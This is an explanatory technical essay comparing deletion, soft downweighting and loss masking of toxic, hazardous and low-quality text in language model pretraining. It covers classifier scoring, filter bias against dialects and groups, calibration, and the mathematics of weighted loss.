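# Downweighting versus removing objectionable text in language model pretraining

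## The choice between deleting, downweighting and keeping

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The model, a neural network, processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its parameters (internal numbers) to predict that text better. Web text includes insults, threats, technical material that could help someone do serious harm, and a great deal of junk. A model that learns to predict such text also learns to write it, because it writes by sampling from its predictions. Objectionable text here means any text a developer would rather the model did not imitate, and every developer has to decide what to do with it.

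Developers commonly delete objectionable text before pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes filtering "not safe for work" content out of the pretraining text, scrubbing sensitive personal data, and then running separate safety training. A gentler option is to keep the text but let it count for less in training, which is called soft downweighting. Another is to keep the text as input without training the model to produce it. Developers who use either method hope that a model with some experience of harmful text will be better at recognizing it, reasoning about it and declining to produce it than a model with none.

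### The weighted loss

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, at each position the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total penalty, which researchers call the loss.

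Logarithms turn products into sums, so the penalty for a sentence is the sum of the penalties for its tokens, and the same holds for a document. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, write out this decomposition, from documents to segments to tokens. It means that one formula covers units of any size:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i \,\bigl[-\log p_\theta(x_i \mid c_i)\bigr]$$

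Here θ stands for the parameters, x_i for a unit of text, c_i for the text before it in the same document, and w_i for the unit's weight. Ordinary training sets every w to 1. Deletion sets w to 0, so the unit contributes nothing to the loss or its gradient. Soft downweighting uses values between 0 and 1. At w = 0.2, a sentence's gradient has the same direction as before but is a fifth as large. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for controlling training data, treats deletion as weighting with only 0 and 1 allowed, and the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) calls data selection "a hard version of data reweighting".

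The formula doesn't account for what replaces the deleted text. Developers usually fix the number of training tokens in advance, so they have to replace what they delete. Korbak and colleagues, for example, filter a dataset by discarding the low-scoring documents and making several passes over the rest. Comparing deletion with keeping therefore also compares the deleted text with whatever replaced it.

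### What a weight acts on

Developers can assign weights to documents, sentences or single tokens. For example, a 1,000-word news report on a harassment trial might quote a 20-word threat. Giving the whole document a weight of 0 removes 980 harmless words along with the threat. Applying that weight to sentences instead would remove only the quotation, and applying it to tokens might remove only the quotation's worst words. Smaller units preserve more harmless text, but they need a classifier that can judge short pieces of text reliably, and classifiers make mistakes.

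A weight of 0 can also mean two things when it applies to only part of a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) distinguishes loss masking, which leaves the unwanted tokens visible to the model but excludes them from the loss, from removal, which replaces them with a placeholder token. The loss on the threat is zero either way. Under masking, though, the model still has to predict the next sentence of the news report with the threat in its context, and recognizing it as a threat helps the model predict the judge's reaction. The method in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) relies on this indirect pressure to understand. A whole document at weight 0 creates no such pressure, since no other document continues from it.

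A weight can act on the loss or on the sampling rate. Suppose a corpus holds 100 toxic documents and the developer wants them to count a quarter as much. With a sampling weight of 0.25, a single pass through the corpus draws about 25 of them, each at full strength. With a loss weight of 0.25, all 100 go through the model and each moves the parameters about a quarter as far. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, call the two quantities exposure (how much data the model sees) and optimization scale (how strongly errors on that data drive the updates). At a given moment in training, the toxic documents' average contribution to the gradient is the same under both schemes, but the random variation around that average differs because it depends on the number of samples. Over a whole run, the two schemes can produce different models. A loss weight is exactly equivalent to a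 smaller learning rate for that text only under plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm.

The distinction between the sampling and loss schemes may matter more for objectionable text than for the balance between general knowledge and mathematics that Li and colleagues study. Under the sampling scheme, 75 of the 100 documents never appear. If one of them holds the only example of a coded insult, the model cannot learn it, whereas under the loss scheme the model can still learn a little from that example.

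The methods also differ in computation and convenience. Liang and colleagues point out that excluding text before or during sampling saves the work of processing it, while a loss weight takes effect only after the model has processed the text and computed its loss. The survey *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fixed weights usually set sampling probabilities, while weights that change during training usually scale the loss, because changing the mixture inside every small batch is awkward.

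### Toxic, hazardous and low-quality text

Toxic text is offensive in its wording or attitude, and writing it takes no special knowledge. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for text that is profane, explicit, insulting or threatening. A forum reply telling a stranger to go back where they came from would count.

Hazardous text can be polite. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studies text about dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve both medicine and weapons. An example is a paper on the mutations that let a flu virus pass through the air between mammals. It may be well written and valuable to vaccine researchers, but the worry is that another reader could use it to cause harm.

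Low-quality text is junk, such as a shop page made of repeated search keywords and scraps of menu text. Developers often define it by scoring each web page on how closely it resembles a trusted source such as Wikipedia or books. Low-quality text mostly harms the model's competence, so the case for filtering it is weaker. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) grants that training on better text seems natural, but points out that every filter removes data when larger models need more of it.

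Toxic text and low-quality text overlap less than one might expect. When Longpre and colleagues measured two widely used corpora, highly toxic documents scored higher on text quality than less toxic ones. Books were the most toxic source and among the best written, so a filter for bad prose will let through a well-written racist novel.

Individual sentences can be hard to classify, and wrongly keeping or removing one can do harm. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters, asked annotators what harm would follow from keeping or removing particular sentences. One annotator thought a piece of cannabis marketing contained a "possible soft invitation" to use the drug. Another objected to removing practical advice about a health condition, because people with the condition would lose information they needed.

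### Recognition, toxic generation and refusal

The choice to delete, downweight or keep objectionable training text can change at least three of a model's behaviours. Recognition is the ability to tell harmful text from harmless text, which matters for content moderation, among other things. Toxic generation is the rate at which the model writes toxic text, with or without a provoking prompt. Refusal is declining harmful requests, and a model that declines harmless ones is over-refusing.

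Refusal comes in degrees. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades answers on a five-point scale that runs from direct help, through partial and plain refusals, to a shutdown that blocks even safe related requests. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tests for over-refusal with harmless prompts that contain alarming words. "How do I kill a frozen program?" is a prompt of this kind.

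One treatment can improve one of these behaviours and damage another because, as Wang and colleagues argue, ordinary next-token prediction ties the ability to generate text to the ability to understand it. Less training on threats makes the model less likely to write one, but also weakens the pressure to develop whatever internal features separate a threat from a joke. Refusal depends on those features and on a tendency to decline that comes mostly from later training. A model with poor recognition could therefore err both ways, helping with a veiled request and refusing the request about the frozen program.

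For hazardous knowledge, one has to measure what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. A model that never learned any virology may comply with a dangerous request but produce nonsense, so its refusal rate is low even though its answers are useless to the user.

### Base models, probes and AUROC

Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues text and may well follow a question with more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers post-train it on examples of good answers, then reward the answers they prefer. The Beam developers used both steps for safety, with data aimed at the principles they wanted the model to follow. Rathi and Radford describe pretraining as the stage where a model gains abilities more or less indiscriminately, and post-training as the stage that draws them out in usable form.

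The best way to treat objectionable text can depend on whether one evaluates the base model or the model after post-training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, note that few people now use base models directly, and hypothesize that a base model pretrained on more toxic text could be easier to correct afterwards. A higher rate of toxic generation in the base model would not be enough to rule out keeping the text.

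A linear probe is one way to measure recognition of toxic text without asking the model questions. The researcher feeds texts to the model, records the numbers it computes internally for each one, and fits a simple classifier that labels a text toxic if a weighted sum of those numbers is high enough. The model's parameters stay fixed. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it when answering a user.

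Probes and other classifiers produce scores, and a threshold turns each score into a decision. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (Howard, 2026) explains that moving the threshold relabels the same items, so accuracy at one threshold can mislead. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful text scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how common harmful text is, which makes it convenient for comparing models but a poor guide to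 how many false alarms a filter will raise on a corpus where harmful text is rare.

### Two opposed intuitions

The case for deletion is that a model cannot imitate what it never saw, so one trained without threats has no pattern of threats to continue. The alternative, post-training, is weaker because it often suppresses an ability without removing it, and a clever prompt or a little further training can bring the ability back. Rathi and Radford hold that removing a capability from a base model is extremely hard. O'Brien and colleagues are especially concerned with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. The developer cannot recall the copies, so ignorance of the deleted text would be one of the few safeguards that remain in them.

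A model trained on filtered data has usually still seen some objectionable text, because filters miss things. Even small amounts can be enough for a model to learn from. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from stray phrases in them. Insults are also made mostly of ordinary words, which no filter will remove.

The intuition behind keeping objectionable text is that a model cannot recognize what it has never seen. Someone who has never heard a slur before may repeat it innocently, and Li, Chen and colleagues make a similar point about toxicity in general, which they think often comes from speakers unaware of the many ways a remark can offend. They reason that if post-training only bypasses the mechanisms that produce toxic output, the model may as well form a clear concept of toxicity that later training can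 find and suppress. Korbak and colleagues also want to keep unwanted text in the training data, partly because removing it reduces capability and diversity, but they want training to steer the model away from imitating it.

This argument also has a gap, because a model might learn about abuse from court reports, moderation policies and sociology, or from a modest set of labelled examples in post-training, without training on raw abuse at full weight. Experiments are needed to find out how much raw abuse a model must see to recognise it.

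O'Brien and colleagues suspect that exposure to objectionable text helps with propensities that don't require precise knowledge, such as a tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests. They expect deletion to work for precise scientific facts, because these come from a small subset of documents. If they are right, toxic text and hazardous text need different treatment.

Both intuitions compare having the text with not having it, so they give little guidance on a weight of 0.2. Soft downweighting helps only if toxic generation falls faster than recognition as the weight w decreases. If the two fall together, a lower weight just reduces both, and a developer who wants recognition without toxic generation needs a treatment that separates them, as loss masking tries to do.

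## Scoring the text and choosing the unit to act on

Developers need software to find objectionable text because pretraining corpora are too large for people to read; the web corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered held about 410 million documents. The software gives each document a score, and the developer converts the scores into weights. Most developers use one of four scorers: lists of forbidden words, small trained classifiers, Google's Perspective API, or large language models prompted to judge the text.

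### Word lists

A word list is the scorer that needs the least computation, almost none, because a program only looks up the words of each document and counts the matches. The count reflects only vocabulary, not how the words are used.

Filtering by word list can go badly, as it did with C4, a cleaned web corpus from 2020. Its makers dropped every page containing any word on a list that was originally used to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, sorted a random 100,000 of the dropped pages by topic and found that only 31% belonged to largely sexual groups. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics. They also estimated each page's dialect and found that the list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2%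 of those in White-aligned English. A word list also misses hateful text that contains none of the listed words.

One fix is to filter documents by their share of profane words, not by whether they contain any. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German language model for phones, sets the limit at 0.5%, so a long document with one profane word is kept.

Word lists work better as a first pass. O'Brien and colleagues compiled 6,178 biological terms and flagged any document containing at least two. Recall, the share of unwanted documents that a filter flags, was 98%. Precision, the share of flagged documents that are unwanted, was 58% on a test set built mostly from scientific papers and 44% after the researchers added web pages. But the list cleared more than 91% of the corpus, so a slower classifier had to run only on the rest. Building and running both stages added 0.83% to the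 computation needed for training.

### Trained classifiers and the Perspective API

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which texts should score high. The simplest kind adds up learned values for words and pairs of words. In others, a modest-sized language model turns each document into a list of numbers, and a small trained network computes the score from them. *Apertus* (2025) describes this method for a multilingual model. These classifiers can use context that a word list ignores, but they also learn the labellers' mistakes.

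The Perspective API is a trained classifier that outsiders can query for free. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017. It scores text between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that study or use the service and counts 29 that used it to filter training data.

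Jigsaw's Perspective API has had several known faults. Early versions scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. It scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so it misses a threat in the last paragraph of a long web page unless the developer splits the page into pieces. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic.

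According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on 31 December 2026. Developers who tuned thresholds to it need another scorer, but switching may not remove the old errors. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets.

### Language models as judges

A developer can give a large language model a written policy describing what to catch instead of collecting thousands of labels, but the model takes a lot of compute to run. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) compared several classifiers for removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Anthropic's pretraining data. On synthetic documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written policy had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of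 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

Running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers tried it as a second step after the small classifier. A model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents in the test, and they ended up using the small classifier alone.

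A judging prompt may also work well only with the model it was tuned on. In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a prompt written for GPT-4o caught 79% of toxic test pages with that model, 55% with Gemini 2 Flash and 23% with Gemma 2 27B.

*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for post-training data, saves money by sending only doubtful cases to a language model. In its example settings, a cheap classifier accepts texts scoring below 0.1 and rejects those above 0.5, and the language model judges the rest. The language model therefore can't correct the classifier's confident mistakes.

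### Text about harm and text that does harm

A suicide-prevention page shares much of its vocabulary with a page that recommends a suicide method. Mendu and colleagues therefore sort pages into three classes. "Safe" pages are unrelated to any harm, "topical" pages discuss one, and "toxic" pages promote it or help someone carry it out. The toxic class includes guides to fraud and health misinformation as well as offensive language.

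The prompt was used to label three million pages. In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 4.1% were labelled toxic and 3.4% topical, meaning that they discussed harm. In FineWeb, a cleaned corpus, the shares were 3.9% and 10.6%. A filter that does not distinguish the two would delete nearly three discussions of harm from FineWeb for every harmful page.

To test the scorers, two experts labelled 491 pages. On the toxic class, the GPT-4o prompt had a precision of 87%. The Perspective API, applied to pieces of 500 characters, had a precision of 80% and a recall of 51%. On hate and violence, the prompt's precision fell to 73% and its recall to 61%, which the researchers attributed to news reports that quote hateful statements without endorsing them. They also trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, on the prompt's labels, and most of its false alarms were again news reports. They did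 not train a language model on the filtered data, so their results don't show how much a model gains from the topical pages.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a developer runs the GPT-4o prompt on a million pages, 5% of them toxic, and deletes whatever it flags. It catches 39,500 of the 50,000 toxic pages and misses 10,500. If its precision stayed at 87%, the developer would delete 39,500 / 0.87 ≈ 45,400 pages, about 5,900 of them harmless.

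Precision would probably be lower on the corpus, though, because it depends on how common toxic pages are. The experts gave 167 toxic labels to their 491 pages, so about a third of the test set was toxic (assuming one label per page). The prompt wrongly flagged about 20 of the other 324 pages, or 6.1%. At that rate, it would flag about 58,000 of the 950,000 harmless pages in the corpus, and its precision would be 41%.

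| Per million pages, 5% toxic | GPT-4o prompt | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic pages deleted | 39,500 | 25,500 |
| Toxic pages that slip through | 10,500 | 24,500 |
| Harmless pages deleted, if precision stays as in the test | 5,900 | 6,400 |
| Harmless pages deleted, if the false-alarm rate stays as in the test | 58,000 | 62,000 |

The true number of wrong deletions is probably in between, because the test set included many difficult topical pages, and pages on unrelated subjects such as gardening should cause fewer false alarms. If the prompt gave false alarms only on topical pages, and these made up a tenth of the corpus, it would wrongly delete roughly 9,000 pages.

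### Whose text the filters remove

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight kinds of filtering strategy. They then ran seven filters (two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality classifiers) on five samples of about 103,000 web pages each. They matched the people named in each sample to Wikidata, a public database, grouped them by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin, and counted how many mentions of each group each filter removed.

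The C4 word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among people of post-colonial origin, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful text worsen the underrepresentation of vulnerable groups, especially women.

The evidence is stronger for gender than for origin. The C4 list removed Western people at higher rates than post-colonial people of the same gender, and the Perspective API removed 0.11% to 0.13% of each group's mentions. Pornography may explain part of the gender gap, since pornographic actor was the occupation the filters removed most often among Western women. The method covers only people with a Wikidata entry, so it would miss the loss of dialects that Dodge and colleagues found.

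The choice of classifier also matters. One toxicity classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another flagged. The quality filters could not replace either classifier. The one trained to prefer text resembling Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of the toxic ones.

### What a wrong label costs

At a weight of 0.2, the 58,000 wrongly flagged pages in the pessimistic version of the example would count as 11,600 pages, whereas deletion would reduce them to zero. But the weight also applies to the 39,500 pages that the prompt flagged correctly, which would add the equivalent of 7,900 toxic pages to the 10,500 it missed. In C4, a weight of 0.2 would have reduced the loss of African American English from 42% to about 34%, and every page would have stayed in the corpus.

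False alarms do more harm when a developer penalizes flagged text than when they delete it. Unlikelihood training, for example, lowers the probability of flagged text, so a mislabelled page about same-sex marriage would teach the model to avoid harmless sentences. Penalizing text therefore requires higher precision than deleting it.

A missed page has the same effect under all three treatments, because the model trains on it at full weight. A few extra insults probably change little in a model that has already seen thousands, but a few hazardous documents can matter a great deal. *DETER* (2026), which uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, reports that 15% of medical documents would get past a filter set to maximize F1. It warns that even a few such documents quickly improve a model's predictions of medical text.

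Developers who filter hazardous text tend to accept more false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues set their classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so a score just above 1% was enough to remove a document. Rathi and Radford found that a low threshold can make even a poor classifier useful if the model is large enough to learn the wanted material from what remains, though it somewhat reduces performance in all areas.

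### When a score can serve as a weight

With a graded score s, a developer might skip the threshold and set the weight to w = 1 − s. This is reasonable only if the score is calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the texts scoring 0.8 are toxic. A thousand such texts would include 200 harmless ones, and at a weight of 0.2 the whole thousand would count as 200 texts.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee calibrated scores. Halving every score leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. But if each text's weight is one minus its score, a text that scored 0.8 now scores 0.4, and its weight triples from 0.2 to 0.6.

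The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort N predictions into M bins by the classifier's confidence, and in each bin B_m they compare the average confidence with the share of correct predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Calibration error is the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. If a classifier averages 95% confidence on a group of predictions but is right on only 80% of them, its error for that group is 15 percentage points. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine safety classifiers on chat prompts and replies. The lowest average errors were 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on replies, and the classifiers tended to be overconfident. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, a newer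 classifier, was among the strongest it tested but gave less reliable confidence estimates.

An overconfident classifier can make downweighting nearly equivalent to deletion, because when most scores are close to 0 or 1, so are most weights. For example, if only 70% of pages scoring 0.95 are toxic, their weight should be 0.30, but one minus the score gives 0.05.

A score calibrated on one mixture of texts can also be wrong for another. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalized the Perspective API's scores on a dataset that was half toxic. Suppose a score of 0.8 was accurate there, so the odds of toxicity were 4 to 1. In a corpus with 5% toxic text, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. The text's weight, one minus this probability, should be 0.83, but the raw score would set it to 0.2.

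To correct the scores, a developer can label a random sample of the corpus and measure how often texts at each score are toxic. The corrections that Liu and colleagues tested include temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant chosen on labelled data and can make overconfident scores less extreme. The developer should also check sources and dialects separately, since scores can be right on average and still too high for African American English.

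If toxicity scores aren't calibrated, a developer can still use them to rank documents. *Apertus* describes dropping the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language. This doesn't require probabilities, but it removes 5% of the documents in a language whether 1% or 10% are toxic.

Even a calibrated probability is not a measure of severity, since an unmistakable mild insult can score higher than an ambiguous call to violence. Nor does uncertainty alone justify an intermediate weight. Let p be the probability that a page is toxic, b the benefit of training on it if it is harmless, and h the harm if it is toxic. If benefit and harm both grow in proportion to the weight, the expected value of including the page is

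$$w\,\bigl[(1-p)\,b - p\,h\bigr]$$

Suppose a page has probability p of being toxic, and training on it at weight w does wh of harm if it is toxic and wb of good if it is harmless. The expected net benefit is then w[(1 − p)b − ph]. This is linear in w, so the best weight is either 0 or 1, and the developer should delete the page when p exceeds b/(b + h). If a toxic page does four times as much harm as a harmless page does good, the cutoff is 0.2. An intermediate weight can be best only if the effects are not proportional to the weight, as when lowering it reduces the model's generation of toxic text more than its ability to recognize such text.

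Developers who may want to revise their decisions later can keep the scores. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese corpus that includes a toxicity score for every document and a separate subset for the most toxic ones, so others can apply a different threshold.

### Documents, sentences and tokens

Deleting whole documents to remove short passages can discard a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford, who also use medicine as a stand-in for objectionable text, found that their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. The classifier also missed some medical text, since about 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token.

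Long documents are harder to score because many classifiers can read only a limited amount of text at once. O'Brien and colleagues split long documents into chunks and flag the whole document if any chunk exceeds the threshold. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, independently of one another. A harmless document of 20 chunks then has about an 18% chance of deletion (1 − 0.99^20), and a harmless book of 300 chunks has about a 95% chance. Averaging the chunk scores can instead miss harmful documents, since one violent chunk among 20 barely changes the average.

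Acting on sentences or tokens avoids both problems, but the classifier then needs context, since the word "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. The developer can act on a small unit while giving the classifier the surrounding text. Rathi and Radford's token classifier, for example, uses the words on both sides of each token. It reached an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.94 for their document classifier, although the two used different labels. Labels can cover more text than the unit being filtered, since token classifiers trained on sentence or document labels made only slightly worse filters.

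The best unit to act on probably depends on the kind of objectionable text. An insult usually fits in a sentence, so a developer can downweight that sentence and keep the rest of the page. A page of search keywords is all junk, so acting on the whole document loses little. Hazardous instructions can be spread over many sentences that look harmless on their own, such as "incubate for 48 hours", so a classifier that scored one sentence at a time would miss them.

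## What a weight changes in what the model learns

If a model fit its weighted data perfectly, giving toxic documents a weight of 0.1 would reduce the toxic text it writes unprompted to about a tenth, but the reduction would be much smaller when a user provokes it. No real model fits perfectly, but the ideal case can be solved exactly, and the solution helps explain how real models depart from it.

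### The distribution a weighted model fits

Let p(x) be the share of the corpus made up of document x, w(x) the document's weight, and q(x) the probability the model gives it. The average weighted loss is

$$L = \sum_x p(x)\,w(x)\,\bigl[-\log q(x)\bigr]$$

Dividing each product w(x)p(x) by the total of all such products, Z, gives a new probability distribution, p_w(x) = w(x)p(x)/Z. This is the target distribution, the one the weighted data represent. The loss then splits into two parts:

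$$L = Z\,\bigl[\,H(p_w) + \mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, q)\,\bigr]$$

The entropy H measures how unpredictable the weighted data are and does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the model is from the weighted data. It is zero when q equals p_w and positive otherwise. A perfectly fitted model therefore gives each document a probability proportional to w(x)p(x).

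This result is a problem for forecasters, who want honest probabilities. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that under a weighted log loss, a forecaster scores best by multiplying those probabilities by the weights and rescaling. In the paper's simulation, forecasts that were always 2.5 units too high beat forecasts from the true distribution when only the largest 5% of observations counted. A developer who downweights toxic text, however, wants the model's probabilities to be distorted in this way.

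Now suppose that a share π of the documents is toxic, and that these get weight a while the rest keep weight 1. Write p_T for the distribution of toxic documents and p_N for that of the others. After a prompt c, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the model is in the middle of a toxic document:

$$\frac{q(\text{toxic}\mid c)}{q(\text{other}\mid c)} = a \cdot \frac{\pi\,p_T(c)}{(1-\pi)\,p_N(c)}$$

The fraction on the right is the odds without weighting, so the weight multiplies the odds by a for every prompt. It doesn't change the distribution within the toxic class, because all toxic documents have the same weight and a cancels. If the text is toxic, its continuation y still follows p_T(y | c), with the same insults in the same proportions.

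### Toxicity with and without provocation

If 5% of a million documents are toxic and each toxic document gets a weight of 0.1, the 50,000 toxic documents count as 5,000 out of a weighted total of 955,000, so the toxic share falls to 0.52%. The weight divides the odds that a prompt turns toxic by 10. A prompt that was 50% likely to turn toxic falls to 9% (odds of 1 to 1 become 1 to 10), while one that was 99% likely falls only to 91% (99 to 1 becomes 9.9 to 1).

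| Chance of toxic text at weight 1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no prompt) | 2.6% | 0.52% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 99% | 98% | 91% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 91% |

Downweighting reduces unprompted toxicity almost in proportion to the weight, but it hardly reduces toxicity after a strongly provoking prompt. Suppose each insulting sentence in a prompt is five times as common in toxic documents as in others, and treat the sentences as independent. After four of them, the chance of toxic text is 97% without weighting and 77% with a weight of 0.1. One or two more insulting sentences would cancel the effect of the weight. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a mixture of well-behaved and ill-behaved components whose shares shift with the prompt. It proves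 under certain assumptions that some prompt can bring out the ill-behaved component however small its share.

The same derivation implies that the ideal model can still tell toxic text from non-toxic text, because it still models both accurately. Multiplying all the odds by 0.1 doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same. A fixed cutoff of 50% would miss more toxic text, but the developer could correct for that by lowering the cutoff. In the ideal case, then, soft downweighting reduces unprompted toxic generation without making the model worse at recognizing toxic text.

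For hazardous knowledge, though, it is a problem if the model remembers the downweighted text perfectly. The opening of a technical paper on flu transmission almost certainly comes from a hazardous document, so such a model would complete it about as accurately whether the hazardous text had weight 0.1 or 1. Downweighting can keep a model ignorant only by making it fit the hazardous text badly.

### Setting the weight to zero

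Deletion sets a to 0, so the ideal model fits only p_N. When a prompt also occurs in harmless documents, the model should continue it as those documents do. For example, after an insult that appears in news reports, it continues as a news report would.

Some prompts occur only in toxic documents. For these, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the loss contains no term for what follows. Two models could therefore continue such a prompt in opposite ways and have the same training loss. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) calls a score "localizing" if it depends only on predictions made where the weight is positive.

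When a prompt resembles text that was removed from the training data, the model still has to produce something, so it extrapolates from similar text. It might continue a string of abuse as if it were dialogue from a novel, or just repeat the pattern in the prompt. The result depends on the network and the remaining data.

An ideal model's behaviour changes abruptly when the weight reaches zero. With a weight of 0.0001, a prompt that occurs only in toxic documents still has a fully toxic continuation, because the training data contains no harmless alternative. With a weight of 0, any continuation is possible. A weight of 0.0001 would have little effect on a real model trained on a finite corpus, so the real model's behaviour should change more smoothly.

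### Loss weights and sampling weights

The derivation applies equally to loss weights and sampling weights because it depends only on the average loss. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two are equivalent under full gradient descent, which computes the gradient over the whole dataset before every update. Actual training estimates the gradient from small random batches.

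The researchers prove that loss weights give noisier gradient estimates than sampling does for batches of the same size. They tested this on a translation model with 56 million sentence pairs for English to Czech and only 600,000 for English to Romanian. The variance of the gradient's size between batches was 2.25 with loss weights and 0.62 with sampling. Sampling also learned faster, but it was more prone to overfitting the smaller Romanian dataset. With enough training, both methods reached the same validation loss. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) likewise attributes the greater stability of oversampling to the smaller variance of its updates.

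These results are about raising the weight of rare data, and the penalty is much smaller when a developer lowers it. If all gradients are about the same size, the formula that Li, Xu and colleagues use for the noise is

$$\sum_i \frac{q_i^2}{p_i}$$

where p_i is a class's share of the corpus and q_i its share after weighting. A value of 1 means no extra noise. Raising Romanian from 1% of the pairs to 29%, as one of their sampling settings does, gives about 8.3. Reducing toxic text from 5% to 0.52% gives 1.04, an increase of only 4%.

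For the toxic text alone, loss weights produce less noise than sampling, because the average over a hundred toxic documents at a tenth of their weight is less noisy than the average over ten at full weight. Sampling reduces the overall noise only because it fills the freed places in each batch with harmless documents.

Sampling can still miss rare material altogether. With a sampling weight of 0.1, a coded insult that occurs in ten documents has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of being left out of a single pass. A loss weight avoids this, but 5% of the processing then goes to documents that supply 0.52% of the weighted data.

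In pretraining, the choice between the methods can affect the model considerably. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the relative loss weight on mathematics, without changing the text, raised the score on a test of school mathematics from 27.7 to 38.6 and the score on a general knowledge test from 31.4 to 32.3. Changing the mixture instead led to different trade-offs between the two scores. The researchers suggest that each domain has its own best learning rate, which loss weights, unlike changes to the mixture, can approximate.

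That experiment raised the weight of useful text. The researchers note that reweighting might also change the influence of harmful content, but they did not measure this. A developer who lowers the weight of toxic text can't assume the effect would have the same size, or even the same direction.

### Where a perfect fit is a poor guide

A model of limited capacity has to make errors somewhere. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of fitting a straight line to curved data. The line must miss some points, and the weights influence which ones. A small language model trained with a low weight on toxic text will make more of its errors on that text. It may learn that a post is angry without learning which of two similar phrases is a slur, which would make it worse at both writing and recognizing such posts.

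The loss of ability may also be sudden. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's learning of a domain changed sharply when the domain's share of the data crossed a threshold. If the same is true of toxic text, a model could keep nearly all its knowledge of coded insults at one weight and lose most of it at a slightly lower one.

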